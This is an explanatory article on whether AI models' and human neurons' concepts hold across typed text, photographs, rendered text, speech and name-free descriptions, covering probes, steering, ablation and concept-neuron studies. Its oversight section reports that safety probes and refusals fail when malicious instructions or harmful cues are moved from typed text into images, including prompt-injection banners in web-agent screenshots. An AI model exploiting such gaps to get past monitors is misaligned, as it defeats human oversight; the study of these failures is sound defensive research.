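# Testing whether a model's concepts survive a change of form: photographs, rendered text, speech and descriptions without the name

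## The question and the tools used to answer it

A neural network turns every input into long lists of numbers, which interpretability researchers study to find out what the network has learned. A network that responds sensibly to the word "dog" may have a concept of dogs, meaning an internal state that occurs however the animal is presented, or it may only recognise the word. Researchers often can't tell which from the network's answers alone, because most tests use the word. So they present the same concept in several forms and check whether what they found inside the network for one form also applies to the others.

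### Five forms of one concept

A researcher can present the concept of a dog to a model in five forms. The first is a typed sentence, such as "The dog slept by the door". The second is a photograph of a dog with no writing in the frame. The third is rendered text, the word "dog" drawn in pixels on a blank image, which the model must read through the same component that processes photographs. The fourth is speech, a recording of somebody saying "dog". The fifth is a description that avoids the name, synonyms such as "hound" and words from the same root such as "doggy", for instance "an animal descended from wolves that people keep to herd sheep or guard a house".

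These are five forms of presentation. "Modality" is a coarser term that refers to the input channel, which can be typed text, image or audio. A photograph and rendered text are different forms in the image modality, and a typed sentence with the name and a typed description without it are different forms in the text modality.

Much of the testing relies on a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from the network's internal numbers. Researchers fit the probe on one form, such as typed sentences with and without dogs, and run it unchanged on another, such as photographs. If it still picks out the dogs, it transfers. Transfer is weaker evidence of a shared dog concept when the dog examples in both forms have something else in common, because the probe may be detecting that instead.

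| Pair of forms | Shared besides the concept | What transfer rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text and rendered text | Wording, spelling | The probe depends on typed input | It recognises the word |
| Typed text and speech | Wording | The probe depends on letters or on typed input | It recognises the word, after something like transcription |
| Rendered text and photograph | The image channel | The probe depends on letter shapes, or on fur and ears | The image component already places pictures near their labels |
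| Typed text and name-free description | The text channel, ordinary vocabulary | The probe depends on the name | It recognises words that keep company with the name, such as "herd" |
| Typed text and photograph | Neither wording nor pixels | The probe depends on spelling or on visual detail | The model names the picture internally and the probe reads the name |
| Speech and photograph | Nothing in the input | The probe depends on the voice or on pixels | Internal naming again |
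| Photograph and name-free description | Properties that both convey, such as four legs | The probe depends on a name in the input | It recognises the properties, or an internal name |

Every pair has an entry in the last column. Even speech and photographs, which have nothing in common at the input, could be linked inside the model by a word. This is a good reason to combine several pairs in one study, and to switch off the components that read words and see whether the model still recognises the picture.

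The examples without the concept matter just as much. If the dog examples were typed words and the cat examples were photographs, a probe could separate them by telling text from photographs. If one speaker recorded every "dog" and another every "cat", the probe could learn to tell the voices apart. Researchers therefore have to train the probe within one form, such as dog photographs against cat photographs, before testing it on another.

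### How pictures and sound enter a language model

A language model splits typed text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets out, each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector that came in:

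new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation here is the vector at a given layer and token position. The attention block consists of many attention heads that work in parallel. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that heads carry information from one token position to another, while the feed-forward block works within a single position. In "the brown dog", one head might bring "brown" over to the position of "dog". Because each component adds its output to the stream, researchers can split an activation into the contributions of individual components, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats as central to the field. They can also turn off one head and leave the others running for the same reason.

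According to *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026), the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads in all, and its activations are 4,096 numbers long.

A vision-language model of this type has three parts. An image encoder converts the picture into vectors. A small connecting network reshapes those vectors to the size the language model expects. The language model then processes them in one sequence with the text. In PaliGemma, a picture of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 1,024 image tokens, one for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels, and these tokens enter a language model of 18 layers (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, *Process then Retrieve*, 2026). In Qwen3-VL, the connecting network merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The model also feeds features from three depths of the image encoder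 into the first three layers of the language model, so an activation from the first layer does not yet contain everything the encoder supplies.

The first stage of Qwen3-VL's training updates only the connecting network, on about 67 billion tokens of data that include captioned images and pictures of text. This teaches the network to represent photographs more like the words that describe them, and rendered text more like the words it spells, so we should expect some transfer between these forms.

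Audio enters the model in a similar way. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), an audio encoder produces one token for roughly every 160 milliseconds of sound, so a half-second spoken "dog" fills about three positions. The developers first trained that encoder to match transcripts from a speech recogniser. Its output may therefore be biased towards the wording of an utterance before the language model processes it, which is a reason to draw only modest conclusions from transfer between typed text and speech.

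A probe usually needs one vector per example, but a typed word fills one or two token positions and a photograph may fill a thousand. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation at the last token for sentences and the average activation over all image tokens for pictures. Text and picture activations also lie in different regions of the space, whatever they depict. The displacement between them is roughly constant and is known as the modality offset.

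### Probes, directions, steering and ablation

A linear probe computes a score from an activation h:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and the dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that examples with the concept score high and the rest score low. The weights also define a direction in activation space. Another way to get a direction, without fitting a probe, is to subtract the average activation for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it. Zeng and colleagues do this with 100 pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and then scale the result to length one.

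Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is usually within a few hundredths of zero, so even a modest cosine can indicate that two directions are related.

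Probes and cosines only read activations. Two further operations change them while the model runs. Steering adds a vector,

h' = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Projection ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction r of unit length:

h' = h − (h·r)r

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) applies the second operation to the direction between the average text activation and the average image activation, and measures how the model's performance on text changes. The term "ablation" also covers cruder removals, such as setting a head's output to zero or to its average.

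For example, suppose a model has two numbers per activation, and its activations average (4, 5) on typed sentences about dogs and (1, 1) on typed sentences about cats. The difference of means is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is r = (0.6, 0.8). Used as a probe, r gives the dog average a score of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 and the cat average a score of 1.4. The threshold halfway between them is 3.9.

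A single cat sentence with activation (2, 1) scores 2.0. Steering with α = 1 moves it to (5, 5), where it scores 7.0, well on the dog side. If the model relies on this direction, its next words should drift towards dogs. Ablation removes each activation's component along the direction, which moves the two averages to the same point. The dog average becomes (4, 5) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12), and the cat average becomes (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12).

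Suppose cat photographs average (7, 1) and dog photographs average (9, 3). The probe from typed text scores these averages 5.0 and 7.8. Both are above the threshold of 3.9, so the probe labels nearly every cat photograph a dog, but it still ranks the dogs above the cats. AUROC measures this ranking as the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If the individual photographs stay close to their averages, the AUROC here is 1, while accuracy on an equal mix of cats and dogs is 50%.

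AUROC is the better measure of whether two forms share a direction, but it can overstate how well a probe would work as a filter. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for unsafe prompts on a second dataset and found AUROCs between 0.669 and 0.840, but at the default threshold a probe would have blocked about a third of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

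### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that a model "has a concept across forms" may mean that the concept can be decoded from each form, that one direction decodes it from all of them, or that the model uses that direction. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

Decoding the concept from each form is the least demanding test. It requires a separate probe for each form, tested on examples not used to fit it, and a check that the probe responds to the concept rather than an accident of the data. This check is harder than it sounds. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) fitted a probe on a model that operates web pages, to distinguish screenshots carrying a banner with a malicious instruction from clean ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.998. When they scrambled the banner's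 letters into gibberish, the same probe again scored 0.998 against clean screenshots. It scored only 0.489, about chance, at distinguishing malicious banners from scrambled ones, so its near-perfect score was no evidence that it responded to the instruction's meaning.

A probe can memorise which words go with which label, so Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, give each word a random label, fit a second probe on those labels and subtract its score from the first probe's. A simpler baseline is a classifier that is given only the words of the prompt, not the activations. On the first dataset in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the best such classifier scored 0.728, and the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. The probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on prompts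 by other writers.

Probes fitted separately on each form can all succeed even when the forms share no common code. In the two-number model, if the dog photographs move to (11, −2) and the cat photographs stay at (7, 1), a probe fitted on photographs separates them easily along (4, −3). The probe fitted on typed text decodes dogs from text along (3, 4), but it gives both photograph averages exactly 5.0 because the two directions are at right angles.

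A claim that one direction represents a concept in every form therefore needs a transfer test. Researchers fit a probe on one form, freeze it and score it on every other form. They repeat this with each form as the starting point and record the scores in a table with a row for each training form and a column for each test form. Cosine similarity between the separately fitted directions is useful supporting evidence. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compares probe weights in this way across different sets of pictures for the same visual concept, and warns against expecting a cosine of 1, since each set only approximates the concept. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) instead starts from a vector for a typed concept such as "Jupiter", adjusts an image until its activations point in the same direction,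 and shows the image to a different model. If that model recognises Jupiter, the vector from text contained visual information.

None of this shows that the model uses the direction. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to read the class of a pictured object from the image tokens of LLaVA-Next, an open vision-language model, and this worked throughout the layers. But when they set all image tokens to zero at a layer beyond the twelfth, the model's descriptions stayed about as coherent as before. By then the model had already moved the information it used to the text positions, and it apparently made little further use of the image tokens, although a probe could still read the class from them.

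Showing that a model uses a direction requires an intervention. If steering along the direction moves the output towards the concept, the direction can influence the model. Ablation tests whether the model depends on the direction, by removing it and checking whether the model then fails on the concept. To support a claim about a shared concept, the direction has to be fitted on one form and tested on another. For instance, removing a direction fitted on typed text should stop the model from recognising the photograph. A random vector of the same length should have no such effect. An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that does, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

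The effect must also be specific. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) took a model's average activations for harmful typed requests that it refused and subtracted its average activations for risky picture-and-text requests that it wrongly answered. Adding the difference to the activations for the risky requests made the model more likely to refuse them, but it generally made the model more likely to refuse harmless questions about pictures too. The push toward refusal was much larger for the risky requests only at certain layers, such as layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B, so any argument that typed and pictured danger have something in common rests mostly on the results from those layers.

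### Why it matters for oversight

Probes already work as safety monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the monitors Google now runs in its Gemini models. The probes use activations the monitored model computes anyway, so they add very little computation. But probes fitted on short prompts failed on long ones, and switching from typed text to a screenshot or a recording is arguably a bigger change than making the prompt longer.

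In one such failure, Li and colleagues fitted a probe on malicious instructions hidden in typed parts of the model's input and tested it on instructions rendered in the screenshot. Its AUROC was 0.512, no better than guessing. However, the test set had only 20 browsing sessions, and the probes were poor even on typed input. They did not separate the typed cases perfectly, while a baseline that used four numbers, including prompt length, did. The probe may never have learned to recognize malicious instructions, in which case it had nothing to transfer. The result is a reason to be cautious about using such probes as monitors, but it is weak evidence about what the model represents.

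A model's caution can also depend on form. In a pilot test by Xiao and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the harmful cue was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the picture.

Monitors can do much better when developers fit them on the form they will monitor. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer where matching inputs, such as a picture and its caption, have the most similar activations compared with mismatched ones, and placed a classifier for harmful requests there. The classifier reached 88.31% accuracy on images and 93.09% on audio. But they fitted the image version on pairs of images and questions and the audio version on synthetic speech, so these results show that harmful content can be decoded from each form, not how well a monitor fitted only on typed examples would work on a photograph.

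## Pictures, written names and spoken names in human neurons

Neuroscientists presented people with one concept in several forms well before anyone did so with language models. Their experiments depend on electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients for medical reasons. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy, and surgeons may consider removing the tissue where the seizures start. If scans and scalp recordings cannot locate that tissue, surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain and monitor the patient for days or weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes microwires 40 micrometres wide that extend a few millimetres from the tip of each electrode and record the firing of individual neurons. Patients can look at pictures on a laptop while they wait for a seizure.

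Doctors choose where the electrodes go on medical grounds alone. Many go into the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, the amygdala, and the entorhinal and parahippocampal cortex. People need this region to form new memories of facts and events.

One wire usually picks up electrical pulses, or spikes, from several neurons, and software sorts the spikes by shape into "units". A single unit is probably one neuron, while a multi-unit is a handful of neurons that the software could not separate. A multi-unit that responds to both a face and a name may contain one neuron that responds to the face and another that responds to the name, so its response doesn't show that any one neuron responds to both forms.

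### Very different pictures of one person

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from neurons in eight patients over 21 sessions. In the morning they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. For those that made a unit fire, they returned in a later session with three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing and showed each picture six times. They counted a response only if the unit fired at least twice and its firing exceeded its baseline average by five standard deviations.

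Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those units responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. To test whether a unit responded to a person rather than to one particular photograph, the researchers treated its firing as a classifier's score and computed the AUROC for that person's pictures against all the others. They repeated the calculation for 99 random groups of pictures. A unit passed if the person's pictures gave a higher AUROC than all 99 random groups, and 51 of the 132 units passed, with a median AUROC of 0.94.

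The best-known unit responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80 pictures, which gives an AUROC of 1. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. The patient read the name on a screen, so it corresponds to rendered text.

Responses to names were much rarer than responses to varied pictures. The researchers showed names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and 8 of the 132 responsive units fired selectively to both an individual or object and its name. One multi-unit fired to the words "Sydney Opera", to photographs of the Sydney Opera House, and to photographs of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. Its activity matched both what the patient took the building to be and what the patient would have called it, so the internal naming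 that complicates experiments on networks could also explain this response.

### Adding the spoken name

Quian Quiroga and three colleagues added spoken names to the design in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). According to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, they recorded more than 750 neurons in seven patients, and presented each person or object as three pictures, a printed name and a name read aloud. One neuron in the hippocampus responded to all five presentations of the television host Oprah Winfrey and, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another, in the entorhinal cortex, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to no other picture, text or sound, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Roy's *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013).

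Five neurons responded to one or more of the researchers, whom the patients had never met before the study. The patients must have acquired these responses within a day or two, so the range of forms a neuron responds to can come from very recent experience.

The 2009 study also found that invariance across pictures, text and sound increases along the medial temporal lobe. Visual information reaches the parahippocampal cortex early and the hippocampus later. Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues (2008), in *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing*, had already argued for this order, based on how quickly and selectively neurons in each area respond. In the 2005 data, 11 of the 20 responsive parahippocampal units passed the test with varied pictures, the highest share of any area. None of the eight units that responded to a name was in this area, so a neuron can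 apparently generalise well across photographs without responding to the name.

The later search for multimodal neurons in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, took these experiments as its model.

### Whether the firing reveals the form

When researchers presented each stimulus six times, they could see that a neuron responded to a picture and a name, but they could not reliably test whether the two responses differed. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, therefore presented each stimulus 30 times. They ran 16 sessions with six patients at a hospital in Buenos Aires. After a screening session with about 100 pictures, they chose three to five that had made a neuron fire. For each person or thing pictured, they prepared five stimuli: three different pictures, the written name, and the name spoken in a synthesised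 voice.

They recorded 450 units, and 35 responded, 19 in the hippocampus and 16 in the amygdala. Thirty-one of the 35 were single units, so there is less concern than in 2005 that a response came from several neurons pooled together. Some units responded to more than one person, which gave 47 identities to analyse. One hippocampal neuron fired about 3.7 times a second at rest and about 14 times a second for every picture of the actor Jackie Chan and for his written and spoken name.

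Most neurons did not respond to so many forms. For 77% of the identities, the neuron fired more to the three pictures of that person than to pictures of other people. It responded to the written name for 38% and to the spoken name for 45%. It did all three for only 28%.

Rey and colleagues then ran two analyses of the firing, each with a naive Bayes decoder. Such a decoder learns how often each spike count occurs under each label, and gives a new trial the label that makes its count most probable. The first decoder learned to separate one stimulus that triggered a response from one belonging to a different identity, to which the unit did not respond. The researchers then tested it on all the remaining stimuli, and it performed above chance for 33 of the 35 units. This is a small transfer test, but the result pools pictures with names, so a neuron could pass largely through its responses to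 pictures.

The second decoder had the harder task of identifying which of the effective pictures of the person the patient had just seen, using the spike count from a single trial. The researchers trained it on all trials but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every trial. They then shuffled the labels 1,000 times to estimate how accurate a decoder would be by chance. For three pictures of one Argentine celebrity, the decoder was right 30% of the time, no better than guessing. It beat chance in 7 of the 35 units. When the researchers reduced each response to "above threshold" or "below threshold", it beat chance in 8, so the exact number of spikes seems to add little.

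To compare pictures with names, the researchers took pairs of stimuli for the same person and compared the strength of the responses and their latency, meaning how soon they began. They then shuffled the trial labels within each pair to test whether the real difference was larger than the differences produced by shuffling. The table covers only pairs in which both stimuli triggered a response.

| Pair of stimuli for one person | Strength differs | Latency differs |
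|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 20% | 8% |
| Picture and written name | 35% | 44% |
| Picture and spoken name | 37% | 55% |

Part of the latency difference probably arises before the signal reaches these neurons, because a spoken name takes time to say. It is harder to explain differences in strength this way, which are almost twice as common between a picture and a name as between two pictures.

So a neuron can respond to every form of a concept and still carry information about which form the person saw or heard. For example, a neuron might produce 3 spikes for most stimuli, 14 for any picture of Jackie Chan and 9 for his name. A threshold of 6 spikes detects him in every form, and a threshold of 11 separates the pictures from the name. "Invariant" often means both responding to every form and responding the same way to every form, but these are separate findings and need separate tests.

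The same is true of a probe on a network. In the two-number model described earlier, the typed-text probe ranks dogs above cats in both forms, but it scores the average dog sentence 6.4 and the average dog photograph 7.8. Successful transfer therefore does not show that the activations have lost information about form. To test whether they have, researchers have to hold the concept fixed and train a second classifier to predict the form.

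Even if that second classifier fails, the neurons may still distinguish the forms. Thirty trials may be too few to detect a small difference, and a decoder limited to one neuron's spike count ignores what many neurons could reveal together. Rey and colleagues estimate that a second picture of a person activates about 80% of the neurons that the first one did, and that the written name activates about 40%. If so, the set of active neurons would reveal the form even where no single neuron does. The 40% may not hold in the other direction, from names to pictures, because the screening sessions used pictures and a neuron that responds only to a name was unlikely to be selected.

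Two stimuli can also evoke indistinguishable firing without meaning the same thing. In an earlier dataset of neurons that responded to pictures of different but associated people, response strength differed in only 14% of pairs, not significantly different from the 20% for two pictures of one person. One neuron's firing rate may be enough to identify a person as either Winfrey or Goldberg but not to tell which, and the brain would need other neurons to distinguish them.

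### Replications and the dispute over features

Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested neurons with both pictures and written names in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, a study from Bonn. They recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients and found 314 that responded to exactly one picture. Of these, 86 (27%) also responded to the written name. The share was 12% in the parahippocampal cortex, 32% in the hippocampus and 43% in the amygdala. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* also reports the lowest proportion of such cells in the parahippocampal cortex, so that end of the 2009 gradient is well supported. The order of the other two areas is less certain, because Rey and colleagues found more responses to names in the hippocampus than in the amygdala.

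A more basic challenge comes from *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which questions the classical view that these neurons encode identity regardless of visual features. An earlier version, *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (2020), reports that some neurons respond to several people whose faces share features, as measured by a deep network trained to recognise faces. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (2025), based on 3,173 neurons, extends a feature-based account to objects in general.

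Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reply that Cao and colleagues showed each stimulus only once and accepted responses two standard deviations above baseline, which could produce many false positives. They add that responses around 438 milliseconds are too late for visual perception and more consistent with memory. The first objection is serious, but the second is weaker because a late response can still depend on what a face looks like.

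The letters "Halle Berry" have no facial features in common with a photograph of her, so a purely visual account cannot explain a neuron that responds to both. But most neurons that respond to a picture have not shown a response to the name, and a visual account could still explain those.

### What the design leaves untested

The samples are small. The 47 identities in the 2020 study come from 35 units in six people, and each patient saw pictures of only a tiny fraction of the people and objects they know. The 2014 review by Rey and colleagues cites an estimate that one such neuron may help represent 50 to 150 individuals or objects, which its authors regard as an upper bound. "The Jennifer Aniston neuron" is named after the one effective stimulus the researchers happened to find.

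They also recorded the neurons without silencing them, so the results show what a decoder can read from the firing, but not what the patient needs it for. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images. This fits their view that the cells serve memory more than recognition.

A response to a spoken name could also be a response to a remembered face. Patients can activate these neurons without any picture. In the study by Niediek and colleagues, cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared, while patients were recalling it. In an experiment that Roy describes, patients watched two superimposed images and used the firing of their own neurons to bring out the one they were thinking of, succeeding in 596 of 864 trials. Hearing "Oprah Winfrey"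 may well bring her face to mind. That could explain why responses to names start later than responses to pictures, but so could the extra time that reading and listening take.

Patients may also silently name the faces they see, so a neuron that responds to a face could be detecting the name. But a detector for one name should not also respond to Whoopi Goldberg, and several neurons do respond to associated people with different names. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes an amygdala neuron that fired to a picture of a banana, the written word and the odour. An odour contains no words, but a patient who recognises it can name it too.

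None of these experiments used a description without the name. The closest is a reading study by Dijksterhuis and colleagues, *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024), in which cells selective for a noun fired again at a pronoun that referred to it. ScienceAlert's *Pronouns are closely linked to names in our brains study finds* gives the example of a neuron for the film character Shrek. It fired at "he" when the passage had mentioned Shrek, but not at "she", or at "he" when the first sentence didn't mention Shrek. "He" has no link of its own to Shrek, so the link must have come from the patient's understanding of the passage. But the patient had read the name moments earlier, and the pronoun may simply have brought it back. Using a phrase such as "the green ogre who lives in a swamp", without mentioning Shrek beforehand, would rule out that possibility.

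## The same words typed and drawn as an image

Typed text and an image of text can contain exactly the same words, so of all the pairs of forms, this one comes closest to changing only the channel. Most researchers who use it compare a model's answers rather than its activations. They ask the same questions in type and in images, then subtract one accuracy from the other. They often call the difference a "modality gap", but "accuracy gap" is clearer because "modality gap" is also a common name for the modality offset between average activations.

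### Five ways to ask one question

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language models on seven benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks exist only as text: MMLU and GPQA (knowledge), ARC (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and HumanEval (programming). The researchers drew these questions in black on a white canvas of 1,280 by 720 pixels. For the other two, they used pages from real scientific papers (QASPER) and screenshots of real Wikipedia pages (SQuAD).

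The researchers used five input modes. In three of them, the model received everything as typed text, everything in one image, or the question as an image with a typed instruction. In the one-pass mode, it had to transcribe the image and solve the problem in a single response. In the two-pass mode, it only transcribed the image, and the researchers then gave it the transcript as a new typed question. If a model fails on the image but succeeds on its own transcript, it was able to read the image.

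The largest gaps were on GSM8K. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Typed | All in image | Typed instruction, question in image | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 18.0 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
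| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 20.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 55.1 |

Five of the seven models lost almost nothing or improved when the whole question was in the image. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points, but regained all of them when it worked from its own transcript. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did as well on the image as on typed text, but fell to 4.5% when the instruction was typed and the question was still an image. It could evidently read the question, so something about the mixed prompt must have caused the drop.

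The two-pass mode measures more than reading, though. InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B both did better on their own transcripts than on the original typed questions, Pixtral-12B by more than 50 points. A transcript can't contain more of the question than the original, so the change of prompt must have helped too. On HumanEval, three models scored zero in this mode, probably because transcription lost the indentation that code needs.

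Gaps on the other text-only benchmarks were mostly smaller. With everything in the image, GPQA scores changed by −8.7 to +1.6 points. On ARC, six models stayed within about 3 points of their typed scores, while Pixtral-12B lost 23. On MMLU, InternVL3-8B lost 26 points, and the other models' changes ranged from a loss of 7 to a gain of 5.

### Shorter answers, and a remedy

Sun and colleagues' explanation is that images make the models skip their reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters when questions were typed and 32 when they were shown as images. One problem describes a hiker on a 12-mile trail who covers 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second, and asks how fast she must walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour. The model worked out from the typed text that she had one hour left for 6 miles, but when shown the image, it answered "12" without any working.

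The researchers also sorted 4,195 wrong answers by type. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors on typed text and 16.7% of those on images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. Because these are shares, a model that makes more errors overall on images may still make more factual ones. Annotators found it hard to tell factual errors from reasoning errors, which weakens the claim that knowledge and logic are unaffected.

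Sun and colleagues also tested a remedy, which gives better evidence. They collected a model's own worked solutions to typed questions, kept those with correct answers, and trained the model to produce the same solutions from images of the questions. Training on about 7,000 GSM8K examples raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on images from 30.7% to 92.7%. They left the image encoder unchanged, so its output must already have contained the words. Training InternVL3-8B on GSM8K also raised its score on MMLU images from 33.9% to 68.0%. However, adapting only the image encoder raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score to 85.3%, so the remedy's success doesn't show which part of the model caused the low scores. Sun and colleagues say that their evidence is not fully causal.

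On real pages the gap often reversed. All five models tested on QASPER did better with images of the papers than with typed text, by 10 to 34 points. On the full set of questions, OpenAI's model scored 55% with typed text, 72% to 74% with plain renderings and 75% to 77% with the real pages. The researchers attribute the gain to the realistic look of the pages, which resemble the documents models see in training. But plain renderings produced most of the gain, so realism seems to explain only a small part of it. The rest may come from a weakness in how the models handled the long typed version.

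The wording may not match either. In the researchers' SQuAD example, the screenshot and the typed passage give the same facts in different words. The main text also says the researchers removed questions about figures and tables, but the appendix labels the same scores as coming from those questions. The synthetic images are a better test of changing only from typed text to an image.

### VISTA-Bench and outside transcription

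*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 questions, each in a typed version and a version rendered as an image. Five hundred are knowledge questions that need no other picture. The other thousand ask about a picture, such as a painting whose style the model must name, and both versions use the same picture. The rendered question is a separate image, so it never covers the picture.

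Across 18 models, the average accuracy gap was 15.2 points on the text-only questions and 10.5 on those that also included a picture. Liu and colleagues suggest that the picture helps a model recover from misread words by narrowing the plausible answers. The gap may also be smaller because the answer to a question like "what style is this painting?" depends mostly on the painting, which the model sees either way.

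Models vary widely around these averages, and a large gap is not inevitable. Over all questions, MiMo-VL-7B-RL lost 0.3 points and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview lost 1.6, while GPT-5.2 lost 11.7 and NEO-9B-SFT lost 31.0.

To find out how much of the gap comes from reading the words in the images, the researchers extracted the text with outside software and gave it to two of the models.

| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
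|---|---|---|
| Original typed question | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| Rendered question | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| Text from Tesseract | 33.2 | 35.4 |
| Text from DeepSeek-OCR | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| Text from PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 56.0 | 56.9 |

With transcripts from the best software, the models still scored 3.1 and 2.4 points lower than on the original typed questions. The models receive typed text in both cases, so this gap more likely comes from mistakes in the transcripts, or from formulas and layout lost in transcription. It doesn't support Liu and colleagues' interpretation that typed and rendered text are not equivalent for the models, even apart from recognition failures. The comparison with the rendered questions is more useful. The models scored 3.7 and 6.7 points higher with good transcripts than with the images, so at least that much of the gap between typed and rendered questions is avoidable. With poor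 transcripts, they scored far lower than with the images.

### When unreadable text looks like a missing concept

Liu and colleagues blame limited perception for most of the gap, while Sun and colleagues blame skipped reasoning. Differences in their test materials may explain much of the disagreement. VISTA-Bench sets 479 of its 1,500 questions in Brush Script, which imitates handwriting, and 562 in 9-point type. 57% of the questions use Brush Script, 9-point type or both, so the average gap partly reflects how legible the text is.

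Font and type size can account for most of the gap between a model's scores on typed text and on the same text drawn as an image. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had a gap of 3.1 points overall, 7.7 with 9-point type and 9.2 with Brush Script, but almost none with larger type or standard fonts. Very large type can hurt slightly because it forces more line breaks. Layout matters less. When Liu and colleagues varied the image's width and margins, Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 50.1% and 52.6%, always well below its 59.1% on typed text.

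Sun and colleagues found that font alone could shift accuracy by up to 47 points, with handwriting the worst. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, found almost no effect of font, even though one of their three fonts was cursive. But they concentrated on questions that the model had transcribed perfectly, which removes most of the cases where a difficult font would lower accuracy. Resolution made a clear difference in their tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of questions perfectly at 200 dots per inch and 57.4% at 50, where people could still read the text.

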